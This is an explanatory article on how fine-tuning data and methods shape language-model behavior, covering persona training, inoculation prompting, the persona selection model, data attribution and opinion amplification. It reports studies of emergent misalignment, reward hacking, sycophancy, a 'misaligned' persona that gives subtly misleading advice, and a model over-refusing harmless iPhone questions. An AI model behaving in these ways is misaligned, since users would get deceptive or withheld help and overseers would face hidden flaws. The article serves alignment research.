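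They applied the recipe to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and compared the results with two methods that don't change the weights: a system prompt with the persona, and activation steering, which adds a direction associated with the persona to the model's activations. In one test, they told the models to stop role-playing and answer naturally, and a classifier then guessed the persona from each response. Models that had only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering worked well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and the trained models stayed in character best on average.

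A second test began with a reply from the original, untrained model and asked the trained model to continue. The first two rows below show the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly. The other rows show how often a judge found the fully trained model's response more coherent than the alternative.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
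| Persona score after DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona score after DPO and SFT | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than with a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than with steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than after DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The advantage over a system prompt is large in two models, but in Gemma it is about one standard error from an even split. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the chosen responses for training, so it may have favored models that had learned to write like it. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model judges may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend human raters and other judges.

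They also had each model choose between pairs of traits, such as pedantic or supportive, and show the chosen trait in its response without naming it. From 25,000 responses, they ranked about 150 traits by how often the model chose them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the "loving" constitution. The three models also shared a teacher, so the constitution may not explain all of the increase.

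The recipe changes the data and the method together. The first stage trains on the teacher's responses with DPO, and the second trains on the student's own texts with SFT. The improvement from the second stage could come from the self-descriptions, from SFT or from more training. SFT on the same number of ordinary texts by the student would help separate these. The preference pairs need a control too, because the chosen and rejected responses differ in both the persona and the model that wrote them. If GLM 4.5 Air wrote both, once with the constitution and once without, only the persona prompt would differ.

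The persona can also affect accuracy through the data. The "misaligned" constitution calls for advice that sounds helpful but misleads, so the teacher wrote subtly wrong answers and the student learned from them. Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 67.4% to 53.9% with this persona, but only to 65.3% with the loving one.

Training on personality data does not always work better than a prompt. Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, tuned two small models on about 582,000 forum posts and lines of dialogue with personality labels. The tuned models were no better than the originals at playing a requested personality, although this result is weak because the three judges agreed so little. The training examples came mostly from people's posts, not from a teacher in character, which may explain why Maiya and colleagues got a different result.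 Neither team tried its own method on the other's data.

### Inoculation prompting

A persona prompt in the training examples can also make a trait less common when the prompt is absent. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on math solutions written in Spanish and in all capitals. The tuned model used Spanish and capitals in other conversations too. When they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the same training examples and removed it for testing, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals. The prompt had largely stopped the model from learning to use Spanish in general.

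The technique also works against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model broadly harmful. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the broad harm in three settings, though the models still learned the narrow behavior. A placebo prompt that resembled a working one but left out the fault did not help. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that the technique cut misaligned responses from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three models, a larger reduction than placebo prompts produced.

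A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), reports similar effects in four settings, usually with at least five seeds each. In one setting, Gemma 2B learned to agree with wrong answers after training on math conversations in which the user was always right and the model said so. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced this sycophancy. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. The more strongly a prompt drew out an unwanted behavior before training, the better it generally worked, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

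Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model in general. The SFT loss shows how this could work. If the model gives the example's next token probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit (the raw score behind its probability) is $p-1$. Suppose the first Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the prompt and 0.9 with it. The prompt then changes the derivative from −0.99 to −0.1, so training pushes that word's score up only about a tenth as hard. This calculation covers one token at one training step, but it explains why a prompt that already produces the trait leaves less to learn.

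Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, offer a partly different explanation. Any fixed text in the training examples can become a cue, and the model may show what it learned mainly when that cue is present. Testing without the prompt would then hide the trait, whatever the prompt was about. In several of their seven setups, though not the Spanish one, irrelevant prompts also suppressed traits. These prompts included a fact about Venus and a line introducing a perfume designer. When they replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of paraphrases, the wanted trait often came back, but usually so did some of the unwanted one.

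They used one seed per result and could not determine how much of the effect comes from the cue. They conclude that the cue accounts for part of the published results and that inoculation also has an effect of its own. The placebo results support this, since a placebo is also a fixed cue. An experiment should therefore include an irrelevant prompt of the same length and test the finished model under several prompts, including some that resemble the training prompt. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, suppressed behavior is more likely to return when a test prompt produces activations similar to those in training, even if the wording differs.

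The prompt's effect may also depend on the training method. Mallen, a co-author of the Wichers paper, notes that SFT needed prompts that described the specific misbehavior, while Anthropic found that general ones worked well in on-policy reinforcement learning. In Zhao and colleagues' GRPO experiment, a prompt that described and permitted the exact exploit lowered the reward hacking rate, measured without a system prompt, only from 41.8% to 23.3%, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points between runs.

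### The persona selection model

Both the goblins and the inoculation results raise the question of why training in one situation changes behavior in others. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires predicting the people in it, and that later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give the example's response to its prompt, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character.

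In its strictest form, the idea treats training as an application of Bayes' rule. If $h$ is a kind of character, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the response, then

$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(h)\,P(y \mid x, h).$$

Suppose the starting model gives a malicious Assistant a probability of 1% and a helpful one 99%. If a malicious character would slip insecure code into half its answers and a helpful one into 1%, one insecure answer raises the probability of malice to 34%. If the prompt asks for insecure code and both characters would write it half the time, the probability stays at 1%. This would explain both emergent misalignment and inoculation. Marks and colleagues consider this strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence.

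Other evidence comes from models' internal activations. Marks and colleagues cite work on GPT-4o that found a feature controlling emergent misalignment. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy from OLMo 3 within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early directions to the activations of the finished Instruct model still produced the traits, so later training had left the directions usable. This fits the persona selection model, but steering with a direction does not prove that ordinary training changes behavior through it.

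Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that after SFT on unsafe medical advice, the rate of unsafe answers about medicine predicted the rate for do-it-yourself questions along nearly the same line in five models, once both rates were on a suitable scale. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line. Training only the last three layers, however, gave a slope of 0.37, against 0.63 for the first three. The training examples imply the same character in both cases, so the persona selection model must also account for where in the network the change takes place. When the trained trait was sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

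Marks and colleagues are mainly unsure how completely their model explains an assistant's behavior and whether it will still hold as developers do more training after pretraining. They also warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for their model look stronger than it is. In one rival view they discuss, training builds a simple router that picks whichever persona earns the most reward. An assistant could then work to keep users engaged even if none of its personas had that goal.

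Riché and Warncke's cue explanation supports a simpler alternative to the persona selection model, in which training attaches habits to contexts and the habits spread to similar contexts. The persona selection model gives no reason to expect irrelevant prompts to suppress broad harm, since a fact about Venus does not make bad medical advice less malicious. Yet one irrelevant prompt significantly suppressed broad harm in the insecure-code setup. The placebo results, however, are evidence for the persona selection model, because the meaning of the prompt mattered in that case.

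The goblin case could help decide between the two explanations. If Nerdy training made the Assistant a nerdier character, jokes, asides about philosophy and enthusiasm for science should also have become more common in responses without the Nerdy prompt. If it only reinforced a habit of mentioning creatures, those traits should have stayed about the same. OpenAI could check this by scoring stored responses from before and after the Nerdy training for these traits, but its report covers only the creatures.

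## Testing the training data while the method stays fixed

If the developer in the mockery example suspects the forum replies in the SFT data, a fair test is to train two copies of one checkpoint with the same method, settings and number of updates, changing only the data. Many investigations only search the dataset, because retraining a model takes much more compute. A search gives the weakest evidence, and retraining without the suspect examples gives better evidence. Retraining with changed labels or replaced responses can also show which part of an example matters.

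### Searching the data for a likely cause

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviors that developers had taught by accident. Developers assemble SFT data from many datasets, each meant to teach one skill and each with its own quirks of wording and format. Tülu 3, for example, sometimes responded with code to ordinary questions that used formal vocabulary. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its SFT data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 also refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and its SFT data contains several refusals to give technical details of that phone.

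A keyword search is enough for the iPhone, but for patterns without an obvious keyword, Murray and colleagues built a tool called TURF. A language model describes each training prompt and each training response in ten short phrases, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". When the tuned model gives a bad response, TURF picks out the phrases that best describe what went wrong, finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses, and counts the kinds of prompts paired with them. For the unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 matches had formal prompts.

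That count is a correlation, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. It measures how often responses with code followed a formal prompt, without adjusting for how common formal prompts are overall. Any feature common throughout the dataset, such as being written in English, would also get a high count.

Changing the test prompts is a better way to check what triggers a behavior. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. About 65% of the responses in that dataset use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python when it answers, so it sometimes invents the code's output. Murray and colleagues added LaTeX markup to mathematics questions without changing their content, and the use of SymPy rose by 50% while accuracy fell. So LaTeX triggers the use of SymPy in this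 model. But they didn't change the training data, so the link to the dataset still rests on the resemblance between its responses and the model's.

An audit also requires access to the training data. Murray and colleagues found similar failures in commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which replied that 5+8=13 was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They could not trace that failure because the model's training data are not public.

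### What attribution scores measure

Other tools give each training example a score for how much it contributed to a behavior. Influence functions do this with calculus. Let $f(\theta)$ measure the behavior, for instance as the log-probability of a mocking response, and let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on a training example $z$. If $\hat\theta$ are the trained weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, giving $z$ slightly more weight in training changes $f$ at the rate

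$$I(z) = -\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

If we ignore $H$, the score is positive when a training step on $z$ would also make the mocking response more likely. For a model with billions of weights, $H$ is too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models.

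Even an exact score would measure only the effect of a small change to one example. Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", and Murray and colleagues found this pattern in more than 100,000 training examples. Deleting any one of them would change almost nothing, so each should have a tiny score, even though together they produce the habit.

A cheaper method scores examples against an activation direction. The researcher averages the model's activations over mocking responses, subtracts the average over polite ones, and calls the difference $v$. If $h(x,y)$ is the model's average activation while it reads response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y_0$ is the response the model would have given before training, the score is

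$$s(x,y) = \frac{\big(h(x,y) - h(x,y_0)\big)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

A high score means that, in the model's internal representations, the training response looks more like mockery than what the model would have written itself. But $v$ may also capture whatever else distinguished the two sets of responses, such as slang. An essay about satire could score highly without teaching the model to ridicule.

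Logit-linear selection, a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues, works on preference pairs. It starts from a system prompt $s$ that describes the trait and measures how much that prompt favors the chosen response over the rejected one:

$$w = \big[\log \pi(y_c\mid s,x) - \log \pi(y_c\mid x)\big] - \big[\log \pi(y_r\mid s,x) - \log \pi(y_r\mid x)\big].$$

If a sycophantic prompt raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 3 and that of the rejected response by 1, the pair's score is the difference, 2. The researcher keeps the pairs with the highest scores, even if they neither discuss flattery nor contain it.

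*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used this method to select pairs for sycophancy and for misalignment from an existing preference dataset, looking only at the first 20 tokens of each response. DPO on the selected pairs increased the intended trait in every student model, compared both with the starting model and with a copy trained on a random subset. Both copies were trained the same way, so the choice of pairs caused the difference between them. This shows that the selected pairs are enough to produce sycophancy when concentrated in one dataset, but they might have little effect when scattered through the full dataset, where other pairs could push the other way.

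A high score from any of these tools is therefore a reason to train again without the top-scoring examples and compare the result with a run that leaves out the same number of random examples of similar length and topic.

### Removing and adding examples

Murray and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on a small part of Tülu 3's data. A dataset of about 11,000 prompts trains the model to push back against users, and about 250 of them ask questions that falsely assume someone invented something, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject this form of question even when the premise was true, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

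They trained models with different numbers of these rejections and different numbers of correct answers about real inventions. Removing rejections or adding correct answers made the false denials rarer, and all the models still rejected more than 90% of the false inventions. Leaving out the rest of the push-back dataset lowered the rate of false denials further, so the 250 examples were not the only cause. A developer who tested them only inside the full mixture would have missed this interaction.

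As in the invention example, filtering can change more than one thing at once. Deleting examples removes everything in them and, unless the developer replaces them, also shortens the training. If mockery falls after the developer deletes 2,000 ridiculing forum replies, the cause could be the loss of the ridicule, the loss of the forum slang or the smaller number of updates.

Editing the examples is a cleaner test. Murray and colleagues deleted only the phrase "I hope it is correct" from the training examples, keeping the mathematics problems and their solutions. Models trained on the edited data never used the phrase, which also rules out pretraining as its source. When they mixed edited and unedited examples, how often the model used the phrase changed with the proportions. Few behaviors are this easy to remove. A developer can't delete condescension from a reply, for example, without rewriting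 it.

These ablations changed the SFT data but did not rerun the rest of the pipeline. To see what later training does, Murray and colleagues followed several learned patterns through Tülu 3's released checkpoints, including very short answers in Malay and Indonesian, and code returned without any introduction when the prompt contained "Write a Python function". DPO and RLVR strengthened some patterns and weakened others, and the researchers could not find a rule that predicted which. The patterns generally survived, and they also appeared in the 70B and 405B models, which share the same SFT data. An SFT ablation can therefore identify where a habit came from, but the effect it measures may differ in size in the finished model.

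A system prompt can also hide the effects of the training data. When Murray and colleagues put earlier exchanges before the question about a real invention in the context, false denials became rarer, even if those exchanges were examples of denials. The developer should therefore test the retrained models both with and without the persona prompt.

### Shuffling the labels

Preference data allow a control that keeps every prompt unchanged. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) used such a control when training Mistral 7B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B with DPO to be less sycophantic. The 1,000 preference pairs came from trivia questions. In half of them, the user proposed a wrong answer and asked whether it was correct, and the chosen response disagreed and gave the right answer. In the other half, the user was right and the chosen response agreed, so the model could not succeed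 by always disagreeing.

A sham version of the dataset used the same prompts and pool of responses, but swapped the chosen and rejected labels at random. Training on either version made the same number of updates to the same set of added weights. If the real labels change a behavior and the sham labels don't, the prompts, the response texts and the use of DPO are not enough to explain the change.

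The sham control does not show which property of the chosen responses mattered. When the user is mistaken, Pandey's chosen responses disagree with the user and also contain a correction, which the rejected ones lack. A model could learn to write corrections without becoming any less sycophantic on matters of taste.

What shuffled labels do also depends on the method. Suppose that a share $p$ of the labels for a given pair of answers, A and B, favors A. Let $\Delta$ be the change that training makes in the log-odds of A against B. The DPO loss is lowest when

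$$\sigma(\beta\Delta) = p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With random labels, $p$ is 0.5 and $\Delta$ is zero, so sham DPO favors leaving the model's preference unchanged. But if half of the example responses in sham SFT are A and half are B, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives A and B equal probability, whatever it preferred before. Sham SFT would therefore make a model that flattered everyone less sycophantic, and a developer who expected it to be a neutral control would misread the comparison.

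### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Reversing all the labels makes a stronger contrast than shuffling them, because the original and reversed datasets train the model in opposite directions on identical prompts and responses. Intermediate mixtures show whether the behavior shifts as the share of reversed labels grows. Liu and colleagues did all of this in one experiment, using the five training sequences described earlier.

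They chose Pew survey questions that the majorities of two groups of Americans answered differently. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They reworded half of the questions in 25 ways each for training and never trained on the other half. This gave 1,300 to 2,500 training examples for each pair of groups.

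Each dataset has 11 versions, in which the share of answers from the first group, $p$, goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In SFT, $p$ is the share of examples that use that group's answer as the response. In DPO, it is the share of pairs in which that answer is the chosen one, and in GRPO, it is the probability that the reward favors that answer each time the question comes up. All versions have the same questions and the same number of examples. The versions with $p=0$ and $p=1$ are exact reversals of each other.

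Liu and colleagues trained three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Every training sequence begins with SFT. For the main results, every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so only the last stage used the unequal data. The 11 mixtures, five sequences, three base models and three pairs of groups give 495 final models.

To score a model, they counted the questions on which its answer matched the majority of each group, $n_1$ and $n_2$, and ignored answers that matched neither. The agreement score is

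$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2},$$

and the amplification score is the distance by which agreement overshoots the mixture:

$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases}\text{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5,\\ p - \text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5.\end{cases}$$

After SFT on 60% Democratic answers, for example, Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 0.72, which is an amplification of $0.72 - 0.60 = 0.12$, or 12 points. After SFT on 40% Democratic answers, its agreement score was 0.26, which is an amplification of 14 points toward the Republican side.

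The table below averages the amplification over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight unequal mixtures from 10% to 90%. The average would be +25 for a model that always sided with the larger group, 0 for one that matched the mixture exactly, and −25 for one that learned nothing and stayed evenly split.

| Training sequence | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
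|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

Every sequence amplified the imbalance on covered questions, as did 44 of the 45 separate combinations of sequence, model and pair of groups. The exception was Qwen3 on education after SFT, GRPO and DPO, at −5.7 points. Scores for questions not covered were negative but well above −25, so training also moved answers to questions the models had never practiced, but by less than would be expected from the mixture. Most of this movement occurred between mixtures of 30% and 70%, and more extreme mixtures added little.

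The two sequences that end in GRPO amplified least. Amplification was 4.4 points when GRPO came after DPO and 12.9 points when it came before. For Llama on the party questions, training on 60% Democratic answers was enough to bring agreement to between 0.70 and 0.77 in four of the sequences. SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO took 80% to reach 0.74.

### Where the amplification comes from

Part of the amplification comes from how Liu and colleagues scored the models. If 60% of the labels for a question are Democratic, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives the Democratic answer a probability of 60%. The agreement score uses only the most probable answer, so if a model matched that 60% exactly on every question, its most probable answer would always be the Democratic one and its agreement would be 1.

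DPO can make the probabilities themselves more extreme. With $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the value Liu and colleagues used, the formula above gives $\Delta = \log(1.5)/0.1 \approx 4.05$. That multiplies the odds of the Democratic answer by about 58, which would raise its probability from 50% to 98% in an evenly split model.

Their own check supports this. When they compared the models' full answer probabilities with the survey results, amplification remained but was smaller for all five sequences, and it fell most for SFT. They warn that the ranking of the sequences can change with the score used.

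GRPO's objective does not explain its weaker amplification. Liu and colleagues ran GRPO without a KL penalty, so the expected reward is highest when the model always gives the majority answer. They suggest that training stalls before the model reaches that point, because a group of responses that all choose the same option provides little signal. DPO leaves the model very confident, so a GRPO stage after it would have less to learn from. This explanation is plausible, and longer GRPO training or more varied sampling could test it.

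The main result, amplification, persisted with two more seeds on the party questions, where agreement typically varied by 1 to 8 points between runs. It also persisted with full fine-tuning in place of small added weights and, in SFT, when general-knowledge questions outnumbered the opinion questions five to one. Writing out reasoning before the answer mostly removed the amplification, although agreement still rose with the mixture.

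Reversing the order of the answer options was much more disruptive. In most cases it reversed the effect of the mixture, so that more Democratic training data produced fewer Democratic answers. The models had apparently learned, at least in part, to choose certain option numbers regardless of what the options meant. The experiment is strong evidence that the labels changed the models' answers in this format, but weaker evidence that the models acquired political or religious values that would appear in ordinary conversation.

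### Undoing a learned preference

A developer who has found what caused a model's political leaning may hope to remove it with balanced data. To test this, Liu and colleagues first used SFT to train 11 versions of Llama, whose Democratic agreement scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They then gave each version a final stage of training on each of the 11 data mixtures.

A second round of SFT could produce equal agreement from any starting point, using a mixture that was always between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they began, consistent with the formula, which gives no change at $p=0.5$. Rebalancing a model with an extreme leaning required DPO data with a clear majority of answers from the other side.

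Some models never reached equal agreement with any mixture. After SFT followed by either DPO or GRPO, this happened for at most two of the 11 starting points in each base model. It was more common with three stages:

| Training sequence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 3 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

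SFT followed by DPO and GRPO amplified new data the least, but it also kept the most of an existing preference. So a developer can't assume that a method that exaggerates new data only mildly will be good at correcting the effects of old data.

Two features of the design make it hard to attribute the results to the methods alone. In the three-stage sequences, both earlier stages used the original unequal mixture, so those models had learned the leaning twice before the final stage, which was meant to remove it. The SFT runs also used a learning rate 40 times as high as the DPO and GRPO runs. These rates may be sensible for each method, but the difference could account for much of SFT's ability to overwrite earlier training.

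Models with the same agreement score could also differ in how easily their answers changed. Among two-stage Llama models that ended up leaning Democratic, an instruction to ignore the question and output the Republican answer flipped 39% of Democratic answers if the model had been neutral after its first stage, and 2% if it had first leaned Republican. Halving the weight change from the final stage flipped 13% of Democratic answers in the initially neutral models and 59% in the initially Republican ones. A single score after training therefore does not capture all the effects of the earlier data.

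### Replacing the responses

Labels can only rank the responses that a dataset already has. To test the effect of the responses, the developer keeps the prompts and has another source answer them. This also tests the effect of habits that nobody thought to label. A second set of responses from the original source is a useful control, because it shows how much the results change from resampling alone.

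For preference data, the developer can replace the chosen or the rejected responses separately. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) did this with Tülu 3 8B after SFT. The researchers collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and built DPO datasets that differed in only one side of the pair. The scores below are averages over three seeds for a set of about 41,600 prompts. They come from AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to compare responses with those of a reference model and corrects for length. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7.

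| Chosen response | Rejected response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response made at most a 2.9-point difference. Better chosen responses also widen the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, so Pan and colleagues built more datasets with identical chosen responses and different gaps. The wider gap added only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other.

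These are scores for general quality, and a developer who cares about mockery can't conclude that the rejected responses hardly matter. Pan and colleagues' own theory gives a reason for caution. If the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$, the ideal result of DPO is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

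A manner such as mockery cancels out of the DPO ratio when it is equally common in the chosen and rejected responses. If the developer then rewrites only the rejected responses to be polite, DPO will favor mockery because it now distinguishes the chosen responses, even though those haven't changed. "Quality" also combines several traits. The best-ranked responses may be longer, warmer or written by a particular model, and swapping the models that write the pairs changes all of these together.

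Changing the source of the training answers can even change behavior that seems unrelated to the prompts. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama 3.1 8B teacher models with opposite leanings answer the same 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, on sentence completion, general knowledge and grade-school mathematics. They trained smaller student models on the answers, then asked them the opinion questions. The opposing teachers' agreement scores differed by an average of 62.8 points on covered questions. Their students' scores differed by 3.6 points for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.5 for Qwen3 1.7B and 5.6 for OLMo 2 1B.

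The student differences are about the same size as the variation between seeds in the main experiment, so their consistent direction is stronger evidence than their size. The average difference was positive for every training sequence, pair of groups, test and student model. Some of this difference could come from a tendency to choose certain option numbers, since opposing teachers differed by up to 65 points in how often they chose option 1 in the sentence-completion test. But the leaning also passed to students through the mathematics answers, which have no options and no visible political or religious opinions.

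Labels might carry a hidden preference in the same way. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) tests this by having a judge model with a measurable preference for cats, lions or pandas rate sequences of numbers, then training a student model on the ratings. Both models are copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, because earlier work had found stronger hidden transfer between models with the same architecture. Regenerating the responses with a model from another family is therefore a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, OLMo picked up more from its Llama teachers than any other student did, even though it belongs to a different family.

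## Testing the training method while the data stay fixed

Suppose the developer in the mockery example has 10,000 preference pairs and wants to know whether RLHF makes an assistant more mocking than DPO does. Even when given the same pairs, the two methods train on different responses. As in the Great Wall example, DPO trains on the responses in the pairs, while RLHF trains on new ones that the model writes throughout training. Rejection sampling also trains on responses the model writes, but the model usually writes them before training. The source of the responses is part of the method, so the developer can't switch methods and keep every training response the same.

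### What to hold equal

The developer can still match the methods in other ways, and each choice changes what a remaining difference in mockery means.

| Held equal | What a remaining difference in mockery means |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs | The complete procedures differ, including the responses that each one generates |
| Prompts | The topics of the training questions do not explain the difference |
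| Reward model | Different standards for a good response do not explain it (for DPO, the reward model has to label the pairs) |
| Sampled responses | The methods make different use of the same responses |
| Compute | One method produces more mockery at the same cost |
| Tuning effort | Neither method had more attempts at finding good settings |
| KL divergence from the starting checkpoint | The methods change different things while moving the model equally far |

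Matching one of these can unbalance another. DPO doesn't generate responses during training, so with equal compute it makes many more passes through the pairs. Using identical settings also doesn't tune the methods equally, since a learning rate that suits DPO may be far too high for RLHF. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used the same settings for both methods at four model sizes and acknowledges that they may not be the best for every size. It is fairer to give each method the same number of trial runs and pick the best settings on a separate set of questions. The developer should pick them by general helpfulness, because picking the settings that produce the least mockery would select for the behavior being compared.

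### A worked example of selection strength

Methods also differ in how strongly they push a model toward high-scoring responses, and a developer can mistake that difference for an effect of the method itself. Suppose the starting model mocks the user in a share $q$ = 10% of its responses, and the reward model scores every mocking response above every harmless one. In rejection sampling with $n$ responses per prompt, the best response is a mocking one unless all $n$ are harmless:

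$$q' = 1-(1-q)^n.$$

With eight responses per prompt, $q'$ is $1-0.9^8$, or about 57%. The tuned model will mock users at this rate if SFT reproduces the selected responses exactly.

For RLHF, suppose that mockery adds a fixed bonus $b$ to the reward. The ideal solution multiplies the odds of mockery by a constant:

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{\,b/\beta}.$$

If $b/\beta$ is 2, the mockery rate under RLHF rises to about 45%, 12 points below the 57% under rejection sampling. A developer who compared these two settings might conclude that rejection sampling is the riskier method. At $b/\beta$ = 2.48, RLHF also reaches 57% and the difference disappears.

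The two settings match only for that starting rate, however.

| Mockery before training | After best of 8 | After RLHF with $b/\beta$ = 2.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 10.8% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 92.3% |

Prompts differ in how often they provoke mockery, so even if a developer matches the average rate across the two methods, the methods will still differ on particular prompts. RLHF would produce more mockery than rejection sampling on prompts where it was initially rare, and less where it was already common.

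The methods also differ in whether the size of the reward matters. According to *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), choosing the best of $n$ responses multiplies the probability of a response by $nF^{n-1}$, where $F$ is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher. This factor depends only on how the responses rank, so doubling every reward leaves the selection unchanged. In RLHF the factor is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so doubling every reward $r$ moves the model further from the starting model unless the developer also doubles $\beta$.

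Reporting the KL divergence lets readers compare selection strength across methods. For the best of $n$, many papers calculated it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, with natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression is only an upper bound:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

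where $\pi^{(n)}$ is the distribution of the selected responses. The bound can be far too high. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs and the reward prefers one of them. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

For eight responses, the bound on the KL divergence is 1.20. In the mockery example, the divergence is 0.67 if the reward model gives all mocking responses one score and all harmless ones another. If responses are long enough that each one is unlikely, and no scores tie, the formula is nearly exact and the divergence is about 1.20. The rise in mockery still accounts for 0.67 of that. The other 0.53 comes from whatever else the reward model favors, such as length, when it ranks responses within the mocking and harmless groups. Two runs with equal mockery rates can therefore differ a lot in other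 ways. A plot of mockery against measured KL divergence, with several selection strengths for each method, is more informative than one run of each.

### Where DPO and RLHF part ways

DPO and RLHF share the ideal solution given earlier if the labels follow the preference model both methods assume and if RLHF uses the true reward (Kim, Bai and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

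But DPO has other optimal solutions, because its loss depends only on the responses in the pairs. Suppose the starting model corrects mistaken users in 20% of responses, flatters them in 20% and changes the subject in 60%. The pairs compare only corrections with flattery, and the ideal ratio of corrections to flattery is 3 to 1. A model that corrects in 30% of responses, flatters in 10% and changes the subject in 60% has the lowest possible DPO loss. So does a model with rates of 3%, 1% and 96%. RLHF has a single ideal solution because the reward model also scores changes of subject. If it scores them the same as flattery, the ideal rates are 43%, 14% and 43%.

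Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a fixed dataset would have to cover the whole space of prompts and responses to guarantee that training finds the optimum, which is hardly possible because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length.

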